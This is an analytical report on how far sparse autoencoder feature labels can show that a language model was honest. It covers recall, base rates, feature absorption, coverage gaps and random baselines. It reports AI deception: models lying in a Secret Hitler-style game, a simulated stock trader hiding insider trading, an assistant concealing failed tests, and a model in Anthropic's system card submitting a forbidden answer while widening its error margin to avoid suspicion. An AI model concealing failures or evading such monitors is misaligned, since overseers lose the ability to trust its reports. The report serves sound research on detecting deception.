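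The raters also need enough information to recognize a lie. An assistant's message that the work is finished reads the same whether or not a test failed, so raters need to see the test log. Automated procedures often use excerpts of 64 or 128 tokens, which are long enough to identify a topic but often too short to tell whether a statement is honest. Language models can do much of the rating if people check a random sample of it.

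Hard negatives are texts that resemble what a label describes but aren't examples of it. For a claim about the assistant's conduct, they include a crime story the assistant wrote on request, its summary of a fraud case, and its advice on spotting a phishing email. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) used sentences close in meaning to a feature's examples to expose labels that were too broad.

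In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features that did this best. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text. In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly, although the text still contained no reasoning.

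The researchers examined 248 of the remaining features more closely. They used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected, write texts that fitted the guess but involved no reasoning, and reword real reasoning to avoid the pattern. Many features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of textbooks. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a reasoning feature.

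The same procedure would work for deception. Researchers would insert the words that most strongly activate the feature into honest reports, and reword dishonest reports while still leaving out the failed test. This can find failures but can't show how common they are. A label may fail on a contrived text and still be right in 95% of ordinary transcripts. Researchers should therefore report results on hard negatives separately from the overall accuracy figure.

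### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the labeled thing is present. Recall is the share of cases with the labeled thing that the feature flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, and the assistant deceives the user in 100 of them. The feature flags 60 of these and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones.

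| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No deception | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

Recall is 60/100, or 60%. Precision is 60/1,059, or about 5.7%, so roughly 17 of every 18 flagged transcripts are honest. Precision is this low even though the feature flags only 1% of honest transcripts, because honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones 999 to 1.

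Overall accuracy is misleading here. The feature classifies 98,961 of the 100,000 transcripts correctly, or about 99%, but a detector that never fired would score 99.9%.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all transcripts that contain deception. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the share of honest transcripts that the feature flags, and $b$ the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

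With recall at 60% and false alarms at 1%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 37.7% |
| 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the examples are deceptive, and this feature would look almost perfect on such a set. It would also look almost perfect by AUROC, a common score that gives the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have very low precision in use. Developers will rarely know the true base rate in advance, so the simplest solution is to include a table like this one with the feature's own numbers.

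At a base rate of 0.1%, the feature would have to flag no more than about 0.06% of honest transcripts for at least half its flags to be right. That is hard in long transcripts. If a feature fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, and the errors are independent, it will fire at least once in about 1% of honest transcripts of 1,000 tokens. For transcripts of 10,000 tokens, which are common when a model works as an agent, the figure is almost 10%.

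Raising the strength at which the feature counts as "on" reduces false alarms but lowers recall. In the earlier table of 10,000 passages, counting only activations above half the maximum would raise precision from 18% to 83% but lose 1,400 of the 1,815 passages with deception.

A feature with low precision can still be a good way to decide which transcripts to read first. In the example, reviewers who read all 1,059 flagged transcripts would find 60 cases of deception, whereas the same number of random transcripts would yield about one. But the feature firing in a particular conversation isn't enough to justify saying that the assistant was deceptive there.

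Recall is harder to estimate than precision, because the missed cases are scattered among transcripts that nobody has a reason to read. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 silent transcripts would contain 0.4 missed cases on average, and about two-thirds of such samples would contain none. A team that drew one of these might conclude that the feature misses nothing, when it misses 40% of the deception. The sample therefore needs a group of known cases. Researchers could find them by comparing the assistant's reports with the test logs, but would find only the kinds of deception that show up in the logs.

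The terms "precision" and "recall" also cause confusion. Several of the papers on labels measure how well the label predicts the feature, so they describe a label like "stop" as having high recall and low precision. If the feature is instead treated as a detector of what the label describes, the same fault appears as high precision and low recall. "Specificity" is even more confusing, because Anthropic's researchers have used it for what this report calls precision, while in medicine it means the share of healthy people who test negative. A report should state each figure as a fraction and define the numerator and denominator.

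### Features that miss what their labels describe

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they found recall difficult to measure. Two months after their study, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described an attempt to measure it, which the company asked readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, for their relevance to four of the concepts showcased in the study. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to use. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not activate on most of the snippets that were highly relevant to their labels.

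For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibers from growing through scar tissue. The examples that the original study printed for this feature mostly came from people discussing books and courses on the brain, so a narrower label might have been more accurate. Other features fired on more of the relevant snippets, but some were less specific to the concept.

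Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels, so a poor result can't be due to a bad label. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages in which it fired, including the ten where it fired most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new passages with the traits these had in common. A feature's sensitivity was the fraction of the new passages on which it fired.

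The method was applied to dictionaries for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The most closely examined was a Gemma dictionary with about a million features, where 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages that should have activated them, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

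The researchers checked whether the new passages were poor imitations by having people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. The averages were between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The trend held across seven types of SAE. It may not hold for a dictionary of 34 million features, but these results give no reason to assume that a developer's largest dictionary has the most reliable features.

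These averages may make the features look better than they are, because the researchers excluded many before testing. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fire on at least 90% of its examples after they cut the text to a short excerpt. This removed about half the features in the smaller Gemma dictionaries and 79% in the largest. A feature for an assistant's own lies would be a likely candidate for exclusion, because it would probably be rare and depend on something much earlier in the conversation, such as the failed test.

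The two studies measured different things, so their results don't have to conflict. Tian and colleagues tested whether a feature fires on close relatives of its own examples, and found average sensitivities around 0.9. Anthropic tested whether a feature fires wherever its label applies, and found features that were mostly silent. A feature that responds reliably to forum posts about neuroscience books would pass the first test but fail the second if its label were "neuroscience". When a developer writes that a "deception" feature was silent during an evaluation, readers will take this to mean that there was no deception, so the relevant figure is recall for the label as written, which is how often the feature fires when deception is present.

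### One label, many features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labeled for an earlier study. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. They labeled 101 features across 18 layers "plural nouns". In their notes on these features, they recorded differences that the label omits, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts".

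McCann also expressed the loss in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and a label supplies 6.65 on average. The missing 2.85 bits equal a choice among about seven features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$).

The usual automated test can't detect this problem. Researchers give a language model the label and a text, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on that text. Two features that have the same label and fire on the same test texts will get the same score, and both scores can be high. Dictionaries with random components can also do well on such tests, which is one reason to run baselines. McCann proposes comparing the feature with its neighbors, for example the eight features that most often fire on the same texts. For each neighbor, researchers pair texts on which only the original feature fires with texts on which only the neighbor fires, and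 ask a language model which text in each pair fits the label better. If the model chooses correctly only half the time, the label doesn't distinguish the two features.

The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for any single dictionary, because the corpus covers two models and many layers, and each model probably represents plural nouns in several places. Most of the common labels concern grammar, so they are weak evidence of how often features for lying and concealment share a label. McCann expects shared labels to be even more common when machines write them but did not test this.

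A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might have separate features for accounting fraud, adultery and bluffing at cards, all labeled "deception". A claim that "the deception feature" fired during an evaluation could refer to any of them. The report should give the feature's index and the number of other features with the same or nearly the same label, and show how well the label distinguishes the feature from its closest neighbors.

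### Deception labels in a game of lying

*The Secret Agenda*, published in September 2025, tested deception labels on lies that models generated while playing a game similar to the party game Secret Hitler. The model secretly leads a minority faction and wins if the other four players elect it president. The prompt contains a script of five finished rounds, and the model has to write a speech for the sixth. By then, one player has directly asked the model which faction it belongs to and said that silence will count as an admission. The researchers classified a speech as deceptive if the model misstated its faction. They also wrote less politically charged versions of the game, such as snails against slugs.

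All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least often, in two of ten games, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied in every game. Most models played too few games for their individual rates to be statistically meaningful.

The feature tests needed an available SAE, so only a few of the models were suitable. For Gemma, the researchers searched the automatically written feature labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", then checked whether the matching features fired during the game and in transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stock trader used inside information and hid this from its manager. The features rarely fired, even during obvious lies.

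The researchers mostly failed to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering it with more than 100 features whose labels concerned deception, secrecy or identity. They turned the features both up and down, which sometimes changed the form of the lies and sometimes made the output incoherent. With a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at either extreme. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lie but badly garbled the text. Turning one feature to its maximum produced guilty confessions, although its label, "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", gave no reason to pick it in a search for honesty features.

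This is good evidence that searching for the word "deception" is a poor way to find the features involved in a lie, at least in these dictionaries. A developer who monitored the features found by that search would have seen little activity during the game and might have concluded that the model was telling the truth.

The study can't give a general figure for recall, because it used few games and essentially two situations. It doesn't measure precision, which would require checking how often the same features fire in honest conversations. It also can't show how often models lie unprompted, because the models were instructed to play ruthlessly to win, and an honest answer would probably have lost the game.

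Researchers have to decide whether bluffing fits the label before they collect their sample. A false statement in a bluffing game is arguably a legitimate move, much like a lie told by a character in a story. If the feature represents real attempts to cheat someone, it might be correct for it not to activate on a bluff. The same bluff could be a missed case under one definition and a hard negative under another.

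The steering may have failed because of inaccurate labels or gaps in the SAE, or because the model has other ways to produce the same lie. The researchers also raise the possibility that features for lying are so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them breaks both.

SAEs looked more promising when the researchers ignored the labels and examined the activations of many features together. The stock trader's deceptive answers formed a different pattern from its compliant ones in heatmaps and in t-SNE plots, which place similar items close together in two dimensions. These plots can't show what the difference consists of. An answer that hides an illegal trade may differ from a compliant answer in subject and wording as well as honesty, any of which could explain the pattern.

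*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) provides a stronger test of the same idea. It trained classifiers to detect several kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B, using either unlabeled SAE features or the model's original activations. The SAE features preserved the information about deception, but on most datasets the classifiers that used them did slightly worse than those that used the activations, or about equally well. The main exception was a group of examples involving pressure to cause harm, where SAE features improved some of the scores.

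## How much of the model the features cover, and what silence shows

A deception feature may stay inactive because its label is wrong, or the dictionary may have no feature for the relevant kind of deception. When a developer reports that no worrying feature was active, readers need to know how much of the model's activity the dictionary captures.

### What variance explained leaves out

The usual measure of coverage is the fraction of variance explained. If $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, then

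$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. An SAE that produced the average activation for every token would score 0%.

Both averages run over all tokens, so rare concepts barely affect the score. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100,000, and missing it adds an error on that token equal to 10% of the average in the denominator. A dictionary with no feature for this concept explains 0.1 / 100,000, or one millionth, less of the variance. Its score might be 79.9999% instead of 80%, even though the missing concept could be the one that matters most for a safety claim.

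Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a good score means that an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time, with some directions appearing thousands of times as often as others. They trained four types of SAE on them, each with a dictionary of exactly the right size. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the directions, though the share that a real dictionary misses is still unknown, because real activations may be easier or harder to decompose.

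A single direction can also inflate the score. Many language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, which place most of the variance along one direction. An SAE can reproduce this direction almost perfectly and do much worse on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained share. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

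### Six facts about the dictionary

A report should state:

- which layer the SAE reads;
- what text the researchers used to train it;
- the variance explained, with and without any dominant direction;
- the share of dead features, meaning features that never fire in a large sample of text;
- how much worse the model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation;
- the share of a fixed list of concepts for which the dictionary has a matching feature.

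Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Later figures tend to be higher but are hard to compare. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explained 67–88% of the variance outside the dominant direction, in models that were mostly much smaller than commercial ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 30 million features, the transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%. It reconstructs the output of certain components across all layers, so this error isn't directly comparable with the 35% or less of variance left unexplained in Claude 3 Sonnet.

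An SAE is unlikely to learn concepts that seldom appear in its training text. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for example, were trained on text without any chat conversations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) addressed this for Google's Gemma 3 models by training SAEs on ordinary text, then fine-tuning copies on the chat models' own responses to user prompts. Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, used only pretraining data, and six of the seven models it covers are base models, which have had no chat training.

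In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on text from a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. A developer who wants to study misconduct by a coding assistant should therefore consider training an SAE on transcripts of coding assistants.

The way developers filter the data can change the reported coverage. For the public Qwen-Scope dictionaries, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the unexplained share was typically about 99 times as high outside the dominant direction as overall. Qwen Team had removed extreme activations before training, and when the researchers applied a similar filter before testing, the ratio dropped to about 1.03. For Gemma Scope 2, the ratio was 2.1.

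Dead features make a dictionary look larger than it is. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, the share of features that did not fire once in 10 million tokens was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features fired. Training methods have improved since then, and Qwen Team describe the number of dead features as negligible in almost all their dictionaries, the largest of which has about 128,000 features. Reports should give the sample size alongside the share of dead features, because a working feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 10 million.

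To measure the drop in performance, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. An increase of 0.1 in the standard loss means that the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs that explain similar amounts of variance can raise the loss by different amounts. SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, raised it more than SAEs trained on individual components.

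This measure is also an average over ordinary text, so it shares the weakness of variance explained. It would also help to make the same replacement in transcripts where the coding assistant hides a failed test. If the assistant then stops hiding failures, the SAE may have lost something the behavior depends on.

### Checking a list of concepts

The most direct test of coverage is to list things the model knows and look for a feature for each. Templeton and colleagues put each concept into a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described each feature, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many areas, but its largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

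Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that was about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance. Accounts of a coding assistant hiding a failed test are probably rarer in web text than the names of most chemical elements.

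A concept with no feature of its own may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. They thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed as an open problem measuring how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

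For a claim about a model's goals, the natural list of concepts to look for is the one the researchers registered before they started. A team that found features for seven of its ten concepts should name the other three. It shouldn't treat the 70% as a general measure of coverage, because a sample of ten is compatible with true coverage between about 35% and 93%.

### How a broad feature falls silent

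Even when a dictionary has a feature for a concept, other features may also represent part of it. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Someone who monitors only one of the eleven will miss many mentions of the city.

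Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which leaves several features that each have an obvious meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use the term for cases where a broad feature appears complete but does not activate on certain examples, because a narrower feature represents the concept there instead.

The penalty in the SAE's training loss explains why this happens. Suppose an activation contains one direction for deception in general and another, at right angles to it, for leaving out a failed test, each with strength 1. If each direction has its own feature, the strengths add up to 2. But the SAE can also point the narrow feature halfway between the two directions, so that it reproduces both parts exactly at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ while the broad feature stays off. The error is the same and the penalty is lower, so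 training favors the second solution. The "deception" feature then fires on other lies but not on omitted tests.

Chanin and colleagues studied this with first letters, where the correct answer is always known. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one feature fired on most tokens that begin with S but not on the word "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. When the researchers turned off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at identifying the first letter. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to find the direction for "starts with S", and removed that direction from the "short" feature. Turning off what remained had no significant effect, so the "short" feature had been supplying the information about the letter through that direction.

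Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. They warned that absorption is a particular problem for anyone who needs a feature to track deceptive behavior completely. They did not measure absorption for deception, and the rate for first letters may be a poor guide to it.

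Some dictionaries have published absorption scores. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives one Gemma dictionary a mean absorption score of 0.08 and an average of 1.16 split features, using a test based on words' first letters. For a safety claim, researchers should run a similar test on their own concept. They can start with known cases of deception where the main feature is inactive and look for other active features whose directions overlap with a deception probe. They can also build a classifier from the best single feature, then the best two, and so on. If recall rises sharply with the second or third feature, the concept is probably split, and they should monitor the features as a group.

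*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* concludes that neither splitting nor absorption supports "equating an inactive coordinate with absent information". The survey adds that a search may fail because of the layer, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder, which can fail to activate a feature even if the dictionary contains the right direction.

### The accidental database query

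Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws a conclusion from silent features. An earlier version of the model had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing its source, and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Anthropic reported that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

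The strength of this inference depends on how often the features would have fired if the query had been deliberate. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $r$ be the features' recall on deliberate queries and $f$ the rate at which they fire on accidental ones. The likelihood ratio of silence is

$$\frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{accidental})} = \frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

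The odds that the query was deliberate, given that the features were silent, are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. With 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.40, so even prior odds fall to about 0.40 to 1, a probability of about 29%. With 95% recall and the same false-alarm rate, the ratio is about 0.05 and the probability falls to about 5%.

| Recall | Likelihood ratio of silence | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
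|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.81 | 8% | 45% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 4% | 29% | 62% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% | 17% |

If the feature with 60% recall fires, it raises a 50% prior to about 98%. A feature's firing can therefore be good evidence that something happened even when its silence is poor evidence that it didn't.

Anthropic said in its methods description that the SAE read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and came from a snapshot taken during post-training. The description does not give the dictionary's size, the variance explained or any feature's recall, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

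The query may well have been an accident. The model was working on something else at the time, and overly broad queries are a common mistake, so a reader might reasonably start with a probability of 10% or lower that it was deliberate. But then most of the confidence that it was an accident comes from the circumstances. With 60% recall, the silent features only reduce the probability that it was deliberate from 10% to 4%.

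The transcript also contains a partial check on the method. Features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared, so the dictionary had relevant features, and they could fire in this setting. But the answer was visible by then, and the model went on to discuss having seen it. Features that respond to such a discussion might not respond to an unspoken plan to write a query that is slightly too broad.

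Anthropic referred to several features, and a group can catch cases that a single feature misses. Suppose ten features each have 20% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. If they fire independently, all ten will be silent on about 11% of deliberate queries and 90% of accidental ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.12, so silence lowers a 50% prior that the query was deliberate to about 11%. If all ten fire on the same cases, they are no better than one feature, and silence lowers the prior only to 45%. Related features often fire together, so researchers need to measure recall for the whole group.

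Gaps in the dictionary weaken the inference further. Suppose a feature for this kind of cheating would have 95% recall, but there is a 40% chance that the dictionary lacks one, similar to the share of missing London boroughs. If the query was deliberate, the chance of silence is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.05, or about 43%. Silence then lowers a 50% prior only to about 30%, about the same as for a feature known to have 60% recall.

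To estimate recall for this inference, a team could set up similar database tasks in which the model has a reason to look at the forbidden records, and collect cases where other evidence shows that it did so on purpose. The team would then record whether any of the features fired while the model wrote the query. Telling the model to cheat would produce examples faster, but a model that follows an instruction to cheat may not represent its action the same way as one that cheats unprompted.

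The number of test cases limits how much silence can show. If the features fire in all 20 deliberate test cases, their recall could still plausibly be as low as 86%, and silence might lower a 50% prior that the query was deliberate only to about 12%. A claim of at least 95% recall requires 59 cases without a miss. A developer that hasn't run such a test can still report which features stayed below which thresholds, but should base any claim that the query was accidental on other evidence.

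## Baselines and control models

A "deception" feature might fire when a coding assistant doesn't mention a failed test, but researchers using the same analysis could also conclude that a model has a goal of deceiving people when it doesn't. They can check for this by repeating the analysis on models that cannot have such a goal or are known to lack it, and then on models known to have it.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
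|---|---|---|
| Random features from the same dictionary | Almost any feature would show the effect | The feature may track a topic or a tone |
| Dictionaries with random parts | Good scores come from the dictionary's size, not from what the SAE learned | The SAE may have learned concepts that play no part in the behavior |
| A model with random weights | The feature only reflects which words are in the text | Every trained model may have the feature |
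| The model before safety and agent training | The later training made no difference | Which part of the training mattered |
| A matched model trained without the suspected cause | Any similar training would have had the same effect | The cause may have side effects, such as a change in tone |
| A model known to have the goal | The method cannot detect such a goal | A goal that arose by itself may look different from a planted one |

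### Random features from the same dictionary

Suppose the "deception" feature fires on 12% of the reports that omit a failed test and 6% of those that mention one, a ratio of 2. The researchers can draw 999 random features that fire about as often overall and compute the same ratio for each. If 40 of them have a ratio of at least 2, the p-value is (40 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 4.1%.

That figure is only fair if the researchers chose the feature in advance. If they picked it as the best of 20 candidates, they should compare it with the best of 20 random features. With a 4.1% chance that each random feature does as well, at least one of the 20 would do so about 57% of the time ($1 - 0.959^{20}$).

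The random features should also go through the interpretation stage. A language model asked why a feature fired during an incident can usually come up with a reason. Researchers could mix the features that were most active in the incident with equally active ones from a harmless transcript. Raters who don't know which is which would then describe what each feature suggests about the model's motives. If they describe the features from the harmless transcript as equally sinister, the sinister reading comes from the raters.

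The Claude 3 Sonnet study used random samples for a different purpose, to check whether features are easier to understand than neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features on average. The researchers also examined 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The features were not just copies of neurons, since 82% of a random sample of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

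This is good evidence that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. It is weak evidence about the deception features, which the team had not drawn at random. It also can't show whether the features are easier to describe because the SAE found the model's concepts or because any large set of rarely active directions would be.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested this second possibility. Besides their experiment with artificial activations, they trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Alongside the ordinary SAEs, they trained three handicapped versions:

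- a frozen decoder, in which the feature directions stay at random values and the SAE learns only when to use each one;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle);
- a frozen encoder, in which random weights decide what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

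If the usual scores show that an SAE has found a model's concepts, ordinary SAEs should easily beat all three. These are the results for one type of SAE at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Single-feature probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

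The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature best suited to a concept. If the concept is the sentiment of a review, guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing some features alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, a good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer about which language Parisians speak is still French.

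The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from each SAE and use the labels to predict which texts would activate each feature. The best handicapped SAE scored 0.87 and the ordinary one 0.90.

The paper's abstract gives three close results: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each result uses the handicapped SAE that did best on that test, and no single one did that well on all three. Across all models, layers and handicaps, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, where each average came from three training runs. Training therefore helps, though less than many people would have expected.

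The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given concept's direction. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach about 0.6 with the concept. With a stricter limit of 0.95, it can reach about 0.3. Under that limit, the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. When random weights determined what a feature responds to, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7.

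Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. In a claim about a model's goals, a label accuracy of 0.9 therefore does not establish that "deception" is one of the model's own concepts.

There seems to be no direct published reply, but other work suggests that trained dictionaries do contain real structure. In small-scale tests, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used an SAE's directions as the starting point for a different method of finding features. The initial score for recovering the true features was 0.87, compared with 0.30 from a random start. Both starting points eventually gave the same result, but the random one took about 50 rounds to reach a level that the SAE's directions reached in five. The advantage was smaller for two other types of SAE.

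Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs trained from different random starts on a small model that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when the SAEs agreed with one another no more than random dictionaries would. After more than 1,000 passes, their agreement was 2.44 times the random level. A developer that stops training once reconstruction levels off may therefore get a dictionary whose features depend largely on the random start.

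*Mechanistic Validity* suggests looking for a similar feature in a second SAE, which would reveal this dependence. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* did something similar with the published Claude 3 Sonnet features. Of 22 safety-relevant features from the smallest dictionary, it found related versions of only 7 in the largest. This is one reader's count, and some of the missing features may have split into narrower ones.

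These checks take little compute for small models. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU. A team can then apply its matching rule for each listed concept to the ordinary, retrained and handicapped dictionaries. If a "concealment" feature from the handicapped dictionaries also passes, the rule is too lenient.

### Models with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't have goals or even concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

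- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a version with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output;
- a control in which the input for each token was fresh random noise, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" sampled 100 features from each SAE, used Llama 3.1 70B to label them, and tested whether the labels predicted which tokens activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

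In an example from the paper's appendix, a feature in a model with random weights was labeled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The passages that activated it most strongly were about Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. The feature was responding to the token "Stark", and the language model that wrote the label added the idea of authority.

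Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, and some features fired on many different words while still matching their labels. In the random models, features tended to fire on one or a few tokens, and the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its label usually fit.

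In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the paper's first version, commenters gave much the same explanation, that features responding to a single token are the easiest to label and random models have plenty of them. One commenter quoted a test from Anthropic's first SAE paper, published in 2023, which used a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture more from trained models, but they object to using average label scores as proof.

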